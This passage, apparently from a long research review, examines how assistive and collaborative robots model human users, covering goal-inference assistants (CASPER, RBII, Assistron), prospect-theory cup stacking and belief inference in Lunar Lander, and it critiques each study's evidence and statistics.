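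Thirteen able-bodied people steered the robot with a 3D mouse while watching its camera feed. In the shelf task, they chose a jar of pasta, drove to a table and poured the pasta into a container of their choice. The toy task had five steps, including opening a door with a key card. In the door task, they drove to one of three doors and opened it however they chose. A run counted as a success if the participant finished it within a time limit.

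Each participant used four methods in random order: unaided steering, CASPER, RBII and HAT. HAT assumes the user's goal is whatever is closest. Its developers built it for a wearable device that lets a person with quadriplegia steer a mobile robot.

| Success rate | Shelf | Toy | Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| Unaided steering | 75.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
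| RBII | 44.4% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 45.0% |
| HAT | 8.3% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 40.3% |

People using RBII succeeded less often than they did unaided in all three tasks, by an average of 31 percentage points. HAT did as well as unaided steering with the doors but very badly with the shelf. Average completion times for RBII, HAT and unaided steering were all between 248 and 256 seconds, so the loss was in success rates rather than speed. CASPER averaged 218.5 seconds.

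The paper reports significance tests only between CASPER and each of the other methods, so it doesn't test whether RBII was worse than unaided steering. But the gap between those two was large and in the same direction on every task, so it is probably not due to chance.

This is weaker evidence against the noisy-rational model than it looks, because the live study used RBII-1, which considers only the distance from the gripper to each goal. Liu, Shah and colleagues chose it because the two versions had similar average accuracy in a separate test on recorded steering. No participant used an assistant that applied the Boltzmann formula to joystick choices. The 45.0 per cent came from a distance rule that accumulates evidence over time, and HAT's 40.3 per cent came from one that doesn't.

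The test on recordings is more relevant to the noisy-rational model. In this test, adding the model to the distance rule made little difference on average, and CASPER beat both versions of RBII. In one recording, the user was holding the pasta and wanted to pour it into a pan, but the rival methods chose a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it. A model of how people push a joystick does little to correct this error, since the user was moving towards the box at that moment.

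### Why RBII and HAT failed so often

HAT and RBII came from research on grasping, but most of the steps in these tasks involved other actions. Liu, Shah and colleagues therefore let CASPER choose the skill, such as pouring, and had HAT and RBII choose only the object. They describe this as generous to the two methods. It did spare them errors in choosing the skill, but it also made them choose targets for actions they weren't designed for. For example, the distance from a gripper to a door is little help in predicting which door someone is driving to.

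CASPER's developers also ran the comparison, after a pilot study held partly to check whether CASPER's thresholds and timing needed adjusting. The paper mentions no similar preparation for HAT or RBII, so careful tuning of CASPER may explain part of the gap.

A failure could come from the list of goals, the model of the user, or the robot's execution of the action, and these causes need to be distinguished.

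The list caused a different problem here than in the drawer case. In the paper's examples, it included the right object but also implausible ones. One error made by the competing methods was predicting that the user wanted to pick up the table. A small movement can mislead a robot that gives a table and a cup the same starting probability.

Bayesian inference can include common sense in its starting probabilities. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that someone holding pasta wants the pan rather than the sweetener box. If the gripper's movement then favours the box by 3 to 1, the pan is still favoured by 3 to 1. With even starting odds, the same movement would make the box the more likely goal. The sweetener error is therefore a fault in how this method weighs the items on its list, and a Bayesian method could avoid it.

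The user model was also poor because it treated closeness to an object as a sign that the user wanted it. People pass near many objects on the way to the one they want, particularly when driving a robot across a room.

Execution explains less of the gap between CASPER and the other two assistants, because all three used the same software to carry out actions. CASPER's success rate shows that this software usually worked when it had the right target. Execution errors still affect the comparison with unaided steering. One participant said that CASPER had understood the goal but sometimes failed and left the robot in a position that was harder to control. Complaints about RBII are harder to attribute to either inference or execution. One person said that the inferred goal was always wrong, and another that the robot pressed the wrong spot, which could be an error of inference or of aim. The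 paper doesn't break down failed runs by cause, so it's unclear how many of RBII's failures came from each.

### Lists that change during the task

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (September 2026), Fu, Xu and colleagues keep noisy-rational inference but let the list of goals change during the task. They call their method a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something unknown with a set of weighted guesses. Here each guess is a possible goal, such as opening the oven.

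A language model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and suggests what the user may want next. The software asks for many suggestions in parallel and groups the ones that mean the same thing. It stops asking when goals suggested only once make up no more than 5 per cent of all suggestions, for instance 2 out of 40, and then drops those goals. Each remaining goal starts with a probability proportional to how often the model suggested it, which gives the system a common-sense estimate of what the user wants before the user moves.

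The software then uses the joystick input to update the probabilities with a Boltzmann-style formula. A push in the direction the robot would take for a goal is e^β times as likely under that goal as a push at right angles to that direction. If the user's push is more than 90 degrees away from the robot's direction for every goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model uses this information in its next suggestions.

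This test for an unlisted goal is lenient, since a push 80 degrees off course still counts as a possible match. The limit on the robot's power probably protects users more. The robot helps only when a goal has a probability above 0.8, and even then its share of control is 0.1. If the user and the robot push in opposite directions with equal strength, the arm still moves the user's way at 80 per cent of full speed, so the drawer deadlock could not happen.

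How accurate a robot must be depends on how much time its errors waste. If a correct guess saves 20 seconds and a wrong one adds 30, the robot has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to save any time on average. If a wrong guess adds only 5 seconds, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. Giving the robot a small share of control reduces the time lost to a wrong guess, but it also limits the time saved by a right one.

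Twelve people from a university campus used four methods: the new method, CASPER, SAPS and unaided steering. With SAPS, they stated their goal aloud and a pretrained model supplied the robot's movements. In the two scenes for which the researchers had prepared the assistants, the new method led to more successes and shorter times than CASPER or SAPS. It did not beat unaided steering on either measure, but it reduced the time people spent operating the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred it to the other methods, and the twelfth preferred unaided steering.

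In a third scene, the robot started with no relevant skills, so users steered the first attempt themselves and the software wrote new skills based on what they did. By the third attempt, every run succeeded, compared with about 67 per cent with SAPS. But people repeated this scene only with the new method, so some of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

CASPER did much worse here than in its developers' study. Participants complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses, and they had to override it until it found the right goal. Fu and colleagues ran it with a different language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and on different tasks, so the two studies' results don't directly contradict each other. But they show how much a method's ranking can depend on who sets up the comparison. CASPER was the new method in 2025, with RBII as its weak rival, and a year later it was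 the weak rival itself. For the same reason, the preference of eleven out of twelve users should be treated with caution until another group repeats the study.

### When the user states the goal

A robot doesn't need to infer a goal that the user can say aloud. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) tested an assistant that takes spoken instructions such as "put the grape in the drawer". A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, does most of the reaching. When the gripper is about to grasp or release something, the software hands control to the user, who can also take the joystick at any time.

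Seventeen able-bodied novices rearranged a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to complete five tasks, each worth 20 per cent of the total score.

| Mean result | Joystick alone | Model alone | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Time | 305.9 s | ran out of time | 324.5 s |

When the model worked alone, it was given the instruction and did not have to infer the goal. It still failed at most of the jobs, largely because its movements were imprecise. Users working with Assistron corrected most of the model's errors, but they completed slightly less and took slightly longer than with the joystick alone.

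The benefit of Assistron was that it took less effort to use. People were active for 56.5 per cent of the time, including time spent speaking. This was about 183 seconds, 40 per cent less than the full 306 seconds of joystick control. They reported less mental and physical effort and rated Assistron as quicker, although it was actually slower. But they trusted it less than the joystick and felt less strongly that the robot did what they wanted.

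Assistron has no list of goals, but it has a related limitation. When a user takes the joystick, the software treats the command as the intended movement plus random error, and combines it with the movements that are likely under its model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the user wants something within the model's repertoire. If not, the user's commands can conflict with the model's predictions, as they can over an unlisted drawer. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and returning to plain joystick control, which is close to what Zurek and colleagues did in 2021.

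All of these comparisons with unaided steering depend on how well people can steer. Song and colleagues report that people who were slower with the joystick saved more time with Assistron (r = 0.762). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, and two unrelated sets of times with the same spread would give a correlation of about 0.71. People who were slower with the joystick also had a larger drop in frustration when they used Assistron (r = −0.564), and this second correlation avoids the problem.

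The participants in the RBII, CASPER and Assistron experiments were all able-bodied, and those in the CASPER study completed three quarters of their tasks unaided. Someone who can operate only a simple switch, or who tires after a minute of steering, might complete far fewer. An assistant that often guesses wrong could still help that person, or it could make things worse, because overriding a mistake also takes steering. *SARI* (2022), a later version of the repeated-interaction work, cites surveys in which disabled adults who use assistive robots preferred shared control to both full autonomy and full manual control. Those surveys don't show how many wrong guesses these users would tolerate.

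## Cup stacking with a robot: predicting choices under risk

A robot that works beside someone may have to predict their choice before they move, and the choice may involve a gamble. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Minae Kwon and colleagues at Stanford University had people stack cups with a robot arm that used one of two models of human choice. One was noisy-rational. The other, called "risk-aware", allows for systematic errors in how people judge gambles.

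The person and the robot had five cups and could build either of two towers. The stable tower took more work but never fell, and it earned 20 points. The unstable tower was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab. The unstable tower was therefore worth an average of 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, one more than the stable tower.

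Most people chose the stable tower anyway. In an online survey of 50 people, 84 per cent preferred it, and people working with the real arm built it in 75 per cent of trials.

### Why no value of β fits the choice

If the values in the Boltzmann formula are expected points, the probability that someone chooses the unstable tower is

P(unstable) = e^(21β) / (e^(21β) + e^(20β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The predicted probability of choosing the unstable tower is 0.5 at β = 0 and approaches 1 as β grows. Since β can't be negative, the model can't give the stable tower a probability above 0.5, so it can't reproduce the 84 per cent majority who chose it.

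More data would not help a noisy-rational robot. The more often it saw people choose the stable tower, the closer its estimate of β would come to zero, so it would end up treating its partners as random when they were fairly consistent. The same happens in any choice between two options where most people prefer the one with the lower expected value.

### How prospect theory changes the values

The risk-aware model is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Kwon and colleagues' version keeps the Boltzmann formula but transforms the rewards and the probabilities before combining them.

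A gain of R counts as R^α, and a loss of L counts as −λL^α. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, which means doubling a gain makes it feel only 1.84 times as good. They estimated λ at 2.25, so a loss feels a little over twice as bad as an equal gain feels good.

A probability p counts as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, a 5 per cent chance counts as 13 per cent, a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as 79 per cent. People therefore give too much weight to unlikely gains and too little to likely ones. For losses they estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a similar curve.

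The theory is "cumulative" because it applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than to the chance of each outcome separately. The weight of a gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. Accumulating the chances makes no difference for the towers, because the unstable tower has only one outcome worth more than zero, and that outcome's weight is w(0.2).

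With these usual values, however, prospect theory also favours the unstable tower, which is worth 0.261 × 105^0.88, or 15.7, compared with 20^0.88, or 14.0, for the stable tower.

The two changes have opposite effects. If people shrank large rewards but saw probabilities accurately, the unstable tower would be worth 12.0 and they would choose the stable one. Treating a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent reverses the result. To predict the majority's choice, the model needs either a lower α (below about 0.81 if γ stays at 0.61) or less distortion of probabilities (γ above about 0.85 if α stays at 0.88). Either is possible, since people differ. But Kwon and colleagues' model matched the tower choices because they fitted its parameters to people's choices, and the standard version of the theory would have mispredicted what the majority chose.

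### Scoring the predictions

To compare the two models, Kwon and colleagues fitted each to people's choices and measured how far its predicted share for each option was from the actual share. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplies each option's actual share by the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, and adds the results. It is zero when the prediction is perfect. They report its logarithm, so a more negative score is better.

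For the towers, a coin toss predicts 50 per cent when the actual share is 84 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.84 ln(0.84/0.5) + 0.16 ln(0.16/0.5) = 0.25, and its logarithm is about −1.4. The noisy-rational model scored −1.3, almost exactly the best result its formula allows. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, which corresponds to an error of less than one percentage point.

That near-perfect score is less impressive because the survey produced only one number to match with two towers, the 84 per cent, while the risk-aware model has three parameters that affect the prediction, α, γ and β. Many combinations match it. For instance, α = 0.88, γ = 1 and β = 0.85 give 84 per cent, and so do α = 0.7, γ = 0.61 and β = 1.21. The first combination implies that people see probabilities accurately, the second that they distort them as much as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, and the survey data can't show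 which is right. The researchers also scored the models on the same choices they had used for fitting, so the score doesn't show how well either would predict new ones.

The very small p-values (p < .001) add little evidence. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, but a test across 50 people would have 49. The sample is apparently not the participants but the 30 random draws of plausible parameter values that the researchers took when fitting each model, so taking more draws would make the p-value smaller even with the same number of participants.

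### Thirty drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues had first compared the models in an online driving scenario with 30 people. Participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could accelerate and get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. An autonomous car waiting to turn across their path would need to predict their choice.

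In the high-risk version the light turned red 95 per cent of the time, and stopping was better on average. In the low-risk version it turned red 5 per cent of the time, and accelerating was better. The researchers also varied whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time, and what they knew about the odds. Some questions stated the probability, while others described what had happened to earlier cars, for example that the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 that accelerated.

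Most people stopped in both versions. The 2021 workshop paper of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* reports that 55 to 80 per cent did so, depending on the condition, when they had information about the odds. Overall, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3, where lower is better. If 70 per cent of people stop, those scores mean the predictions were off by about 4 and 13 percentage points. The whole difference came from the low-risk version, since the two models did equally well in the high-risk version, where most people made the better choice.

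Here the usual parameters of prospect theory do predict caution. Suppose the late fine is $35. A 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, so accelerating is cheaper than stopping. But people who treat that 5 per cent as 11 per cent and follow the theory's curve for losses would find the gamble about as bad as a certain loss of $41, so they would stop. In this theory, unlikely losses make people cautious, while unlikely gains, such as the unstable tower's 105 points, tempt them to gamble. The driving result therefore fits the theory more naturally than the tower result does.

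In a follow-up, the researchers kept the high-risk odds and simulated drivers who increasingly preferred to accelerate. The risk-aware model fitted these reckless drivers well, and the noisy-rational model didn't. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that their model can handle errors in either direction. But because the model can fit both cautious and reckless drivers, its fit to the cautious ones is only weak evidence for the theory.

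### Ten people and a real arm

The live study avoids some of these problems because it measured what happened when a robot acted on each model. Ten members of the Stanford community took part, and six of them had worked with this type of robot before. Each participant built ten practice towers, five with each version of the robot, in a mixed order. They then built one recorded tower with each version, and the researchers balanced which version came first.

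The robot had to help by picking up cups without getting in the person's way. The noisy-rational robot expected its partner to build the unstable tower and reached for a cup to suit. When the person wanted the stable tower, the two often reached for the same cup, and the robot had to correct its mistake. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". The risk-aware robot expected the stable tower and usually chose a cup that fitted the person's plan.

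People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05). The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and the 9 reflects the ten participants. The risk-aware robot's hand also travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Kwon and colleagues report this difference as significant too, but its t is just below the 2.26 required for p < .05 in a two-sided test with ten people.

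They measure safety by the distance the robot's arm travels, reasoning that it travels further when it has to replan after interfering with someone. Distance is a reasonable sign of interference but an indirect measure of danger, since a short movement can still hit a hand.

Participants felt they had worked more efficiently with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 3.01, p < .05). Their preference for working with it was marginally significant (t(9) = 2.09, p < .07). They also rated it better on enjoyment and on how well it understood and predicted them, but these differences were not significant.

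Predicting people's choices better probably made the robot a better partner. The study had no condition in which people stacked the cups alone, so it can't show whether either robot was better than no robot. The results also support predicting the right tower more than they support prospect theory. There were only two towers to choose between, so a robot that simply counted the answers to the online survey would also have expected people to choose the stable one. It would presumably have saved the same time without any theory of how people perceive risk.

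Some of the delay may also have come from how the noisy-rational robot used its prediction. When fitted to the online choices, its model gave the unstable tower a probability of only about 51 per cent. If its prediction in the laboratory was about as uncertain, the robot reached for a cup with little better than chance accuracy. The open-ended assistant of Fu and colleagues, which does not intervene until a goal has a probability above 0.8, would have waited for the person's first move. Waiting also takes time, but it might have avoided many of the clashes while keeping the same human model.

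### A difference of one point

The designers made the two towers almost equally valuable on average, and small changes to the assumptions therefore reverse which one is better.

The unstable tower is the better choice only if its chance of standing is above 20/105, or 19.0 per cent. The true figure was 20 per cent, and participants had to learn it from experience. Online participants watched five videos of each tower, and the unstable tower stood in one of its five. Laboratory participants learned from their practice trials. Someone who built the unstable tower five times had a 33 per cent chance of seeing it fall every time. Anyone who saw five falls would have had good reason to build the stable tower, even without distorting probabilities or disliking risk.

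People may also have cared about something besides points. If the satisfaction of building a tower that stays up is worth more than 1.25 points to the builder, the stable tower is better on average. But the stable tower also takes more work, which makes it less appealing, and the calculation includes neither the satisfaction nor the work.

Ordinary risk aversion would also explain the majority's choice. The noisy-rational model assumes only that people tend to choose what they value more, and it leaves open how value rises with points. The unstable tower stands only one time in five, so if 105 points feel less than five times as good as 20, the stable tower has the higher value and the Boltzmann formula predicts the majority correctly. The tower choice does rule out a narrower model in which people value every point equally and know the exact odds. Many designers make those assumptions, so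 the finding still matters to them. But a single extra parameter for the value of points would correct the prediction, without the probability curve at the centre of prospect theory.

When Kwon and colleagues gave the driving participants options with very different expected rewards, 93 per cent of their choices were optimal. A noisy-rational model predicts such choices well. If one option is worth 100 points more than another, a model with β = 0.026 predicts that people will choose it 93 per cent of the time. With the same β, the model predicts that they will choose the unstable tower 50.6 per cent of the time, almost an even split.

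A bad human model can make an assistant perform worse even when the person's options differ little in expected value. Someone who builds the stable tower gives up one point on average, but a robot that predicted the other tower still grabs the wrong cup and has to start again.

### Choices that the models had not seen

An appendix to the 2020 paper reports a fairer test of how well the two models predict choices. Seventeen people played two maze games, with two minutes for each, in which roads carried different rewards. Players knew that they had a 95 per cent chance of being in one version of the maze and a 5 per cent chance of being in another, where some rewards were very different. The researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and scored their predictions of the person's route through the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new routes better (p < .05).

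Some individual choices are also harder to explain by a general dislike of risk. Twelve of the 17 players chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. But 15 of the 17 turned down a road that offered 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, and took a nearly certain 0.9 points instead, although the risky road was worth about 1.1 points on average.

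With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, prospect theory predicts both majorities. The 5 per cent chance of 25 points is worth 2.2, against 1.8 for the certain 2 points. The risky road is worth slightly less than zero, because the theory overweights both the chance of the loss and its size. A noisy-rational model that takes points at face value predicts neither majority, and one that adds only a dislike of risk would fail to predict the first.

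This is better evidence for the theory than the towers are, because the scoring used new choices and the usual parameters give predictions in the right direction. But the test used recorded behaviour from a small group, and no robot acted on the predictions.

### Later tests of risk-aware models

Researchers have since applied prospect theory to other tasks with robots. None of the studies below tested a risk-aware assistant against a noisy-rational one with live users, so they can't directly confirm the cup-stacking result.

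The closest study is of a robot that misjudges its partner's attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) showed in simulation that an agent that inferred this attitude coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner. They had already reported an experiment with people in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, eds., 2025). The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games pursuing a target together with a robot. There were two robots, one that expected a cautious partner and one that expected a bold partner.

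When the robot's expectation was wrong, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer, and people trusted the robot less. Teams also took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was bold, so the robot led people away from their preferred level of risk. A risk-aware model can therefore do harm if its parameters don't suit the user. The experiment had no noisy-rational robot for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a badly tuned risk-aware model is worse than the simpler noisy-rational one.

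The researchers also used instructions to create the participants' attitudes to risk. They warned some people of a high chance of a large penalty and told others of a low chance of a small one, and they excluded eight people who didn't behave accordingly. But it is rational to avoid a risk after hearing that the penalty is large and likely, so a noisy-rational model with the same information would predict caution too. The experiment is better evidence that a robot needs to know what its partner believes about the odds than that it needs prospect theory.

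In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to risk while in physical contact with a robot. Ten people held a handle that the robot would either move towards a target or push to the side. A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, from 10 to 90 per cent, and people decided beforehand whether to brace against it. Five braced almost regardless of the odds, and one of them explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". The other five braced more often as the risk rose.

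Prospect theory described these choices about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical model that makes no psychological assumptions. Prospect theory's fitted parameters also changed markedly when the fitting began from different values. At a 10 per cent risk, the five people who adjusted to the odds typically braced in fewer than 10 per cent of trials. Lin and colleagues describe this as an under-reaction, but it needn't be an error. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the effort of bracing subtracts 1, bracing gives a higher expected score only when the chance of a push is above 50 per cent, so the best response to a 10 per cent risk is never to brace.

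A larger online study used a scoring method that favours prospect theory. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), Suresh, Taylor and colleagues asked 82 people to choose routes through an imaginary supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic, where shorter routes passed more people who might cough on them. For each person, the researchers measured how far the choices departed from three patterns: following expected risk, avoiding risk, and being insensitive to it. They scored an expected-risk model on the first departure alone but scored prospect theory on the smallest of the three, so prospect theory was bound to score at least as well.

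The extra parameters can hinder learning when they aren't needed to describe people's choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, trained programs to infer simulated users' preferences from their choices between risky robot movements. A program that allowed for prospect theory learned much better when the users followed it, but a simpler program did better with the same amount of data when the users maximised expected value. Kwon and colleagues likewise warn that their model could overfit if the robot has too few observations.

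A risk-aware model also leaves open how the robot should use its prediction. Kwon and colleagues' robot predicted the cautious choice in order to fit in with it. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, propose instead that a robot that knows its partner is risk-averse should remove the bias and make the more rational choice. In the cup-stacking task, the robot would build the unstable tower. Over the two recorded trials, the person would then average 42 points instead of a certain 40, but would have a 64 per cent chance of scoring nothing. Many people would reasonably prefer the certain 40, and a robot that made the choice for them would be imposing its designer's attitude to risk.

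## Lunar Lander: users with mistaken beliefs about the physics

Besides misjudging gambles, people can misjudge how a machine works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues studied players of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The player controls a main engine and two side thrusters, and often crashes.

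The researchers propose that a player's inputs may be close to optimal for the physics she imagines. Suppose the craft is falling at 10 metres per second, and she thinks the engine will slow it by 5 metres per second every second. She expects it to stop within 10 metres, so she starts braking at that height. But gravity is stronger than she thinks, so the engine slows the craft by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The craft needs 20 metres to stop, and it hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. She will make the same mistake on every landing until she corrects her belief about gravity.

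### From inputs to beliefs and back

The researchers first record people playing towards known landing sites. Software then searches for the physics under which the recorded inputs would have made most sense. For each candidate physics T, it calculates the value of every input as

Q(s, a) = E[R + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

Here s is the craft's current state, including its position, speed and tilt, and a is the input. R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The Boltzmann formula, with β fixed at 1, turns these values into a probability for each input. The software searches for the physics that makes the recorded inputs most probable.

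Recordings don't show where the player expected the craft to go, so the software has to work this out from her inputs. Fitting a model to the craft's movements would only recover the game's real physics.

During assisted play, the software calculates where each input would lead under the physics the player imagines, then takes the real action that comes closest to that result. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. If a player believes that a key moves the lander left when it actually moves it down, the software moves the lander left.

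At this stage the software doesn't need a list of goals, so it can't pull someone towards a notepad when they want a drawer, as Jonnavittula and Losey's robot arm did. But if its estimate of the user's beliefs is wrong, it will mistranslate their inputs whatever their goal is.

### Why one task is not enough

A player's actions on a single task are consistent with too many possible beliefs. Suppose a player on a grid presses "left" when the target is five squares above her. She may believe that "left" moves her up one square, but the press makes at least as much sense if she believes it moves her up five. If she presses "left" again when the target is one square above the same starting point, the second belief no longer fits, because she would expect to overshoot.

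Reddy and colleagues confirmed this with simulated users on a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The software recovered the users' beliefs more accurately when it had more training tasks. It also did much better when a user mixed up the keys the same way on every square than when the mix-up changed from square to square.

In Lunar Lander, the tasks were to land at nine different sites. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and used the software to estimate how well each explained the players' inputs. Game speed affected the fit far more than the other six settings, so they then varied it alone. A slower game, in which forces are smaller, explained the inputs best.

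The method can infer only beliefs that these settings can express. If a player mixed up the left and right thrusters, it would still infer that they imagined an unusual engine power or game speed.

### Twelve players with and without help

Twelve people, with an average age of 24, practised for 9 to 18 games and then played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, with the order balanced across players. With assistance, they landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33; both p < 0.0001). With two conditions, F is the square of the t statistic, so each improvement was more than ten times its standard error.

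Players also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in the second row.

| Mean agreement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
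| "I improved over time" | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first row fits the theory well, because the software is meant to carry out what players intend instead of what they press. The third row doesn't show that players had learned the real physics, because the assistance makes the craft behave more as they expect, so the game should feel more intuitive even if their beliefs stay the same. The last row shows that many still crashed.

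Players switched between actions 84 times a minute with assistance and 18 times without, and the faster switching helped them keep the craft stable. If these figures count the craft's actions rather than players' key presses, the software made some of the switches itself.

The software helped each player using beliefs fitted to earlier players' games, because some people had to play with assistance before the researchers had any unassisted games from them. When the researchers later fitted beliefs to each person's own games, they got the same result. The players apparently shared one error, so a single fixed correction could have worked for all of them.

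### Other explanations for the gain

The study compared assistance with no assistance, which in a narrow sense also compares two human models. If the software had assumed that players understood the physics perfectly, it would have treated the real result of each input as the intended one and carried out the input unchanged, which is the same as no assistance. But the study didn't test a conventional noisy-rational assistant, which would infer the landing site and help the player steer there.

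Copilots can also greatly improve on unassisted play without a model of the player's beliefs. The same three researchers tested one in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), again with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The copilot learned by trial and error which actions lead to safe landings, with penalties for speed and tilt. When the player's input was much worse than the best available action, the copilot substituted the most similar action that was good enough. Success rose (F(1,11) = 165.0), crashes fell (F(1,11) = 260.0), and player and copilot together switched actions faster than players alone. The researchers had made the craft's legs sturdier for this study, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

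*To the Noise and Back* (2023) describes another copilot that raised people's success in the game (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁷). It used a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. *FlashBack* (2025) describes a related copilot that predicts which state the user's input would lead to and uses that state as its estimate of the user's short-term intention. Reddy and colleagues reject the assumption that the predicted result of an input is the intended one. Having players use both this kind of copilot and one that models their beliefs would be a good test of whether modelling beliefs helps.

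Slowing the craft may also explain part of the gain. In the 2018 belief study, assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. A third condition that only limited speed would have separated the two explanations.

The fitted belief could instead reflect how quickly a player can change keys. She may know exactly how fast the craft falls but be unable to switch keys in time. Her inputs would then suit a slower game, and the software would wrongly infer that she misunderstands the physics.

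A simulated pilot in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how much a lag alone can reduce successful landings. The pilot had learned the real physics, but at each step it had an 85 per cent chance of repeating its last action. At 50 steps a second, it could make a fresh choice about every 0.13 seconds on average. It landed successfully in 15 per cent of games and crashed in 75 per cent, while the best pilot without the lag landed in 72 per cent and crashed in 3 per cent.

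In the same simulations, this laggy pilot got more help from a copilot that inferred the landing site using a near-optimal model of the pilot than from a copilot that used the pilot's raw inputs. The standard assumption can evidently work when users are slow but not mistaken. Another simulated pilot ignored gravity and never fired the main engine. It succeeded in 46 per cent of games with a copilot trained on its own kind of play, but in no more than 10 per cent with copilots trained on other pilots or on no pilot. Both pilots were programs with flaws chosen by the researchers, but the results suggest that the right kind of help depends on why a person crashes.

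Experiments with real people also show that speed itself is a problem. In *RoboDyna* (2026), 12 people with a background in robotics did tasks in a simulator, sometimes by acting on the scene directly and sometimes by steering robot arms. On tasks that required predicting an object's path, success fell from 67 per cent with direct control to 27 per cent with the arms. People presumably understood the object's motion equally well both times, so the drop may have come from the arms taking longer to use, although people could also have misjudged how the arms would move. In *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation* (Carducci, 2024), people tracked a target by turning their wrists. They could compensate for the behaviour of the device between them and the target, but much less so as the task became faster.

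This ambiguity arises because the 2018 method still treats players as Boltzmann-rational within their own beliefs. It therefore models any other repeated fault, such as slow key presses or a failure to plan ahead, as a mistaken belief about the physics. The assistance may still work, since a correction for players who believe the game runs slower may also help players who press keys slowly, but its success is therefore weak evidence about what players believe.

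### Inferring what misguided users want

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether mistaken beliefs can mislead an observer about someone's aims. They simulated a user who moved around a grid but had mixed up the keys, and used software to infer from the moves which squares the user valued. The standard noisy-rational method, which assumed the user knew what the keys did, failed. It inferred the values accurately once the researchers supplied the beliefs their own method had recovered from other tasks. A rival method that learned beliefs and values together did better than chance but much worse than the standard method with the recovered beliefs.

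This result is separate from the Lunar Lander study and is stronger in one respect, because it comes from a direct comparison of the two human models. But the user was a program, and its only fault was the kind the method is designed to detect.

Hong and Bhatia came closer to real behaviour by recording ten people playing Lunar Lander. These players also failed to allow properly for gravity, and they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. Hong and Bhatia trained a model to imitate the recorded play and treated this clone as the true human. They then inferred the pad's position using various mixtures of the clone and a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred position shrank gradually as the mixture moved closer to the clone, so even a partly correct human model was useful. However, the most accurate model was correct by construction, because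 the clone was also treated as the true human, and no one received any assistance in this test.

### Changing what the user sees

When a user acts on a false belief, an assistant can try to correct the belief without changing the controls. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) tested this with 12 people in *Assisted Perception*. Their software estimates how a user interprets what is on the screen, then changes the display so that the user should reach the right conclusion.

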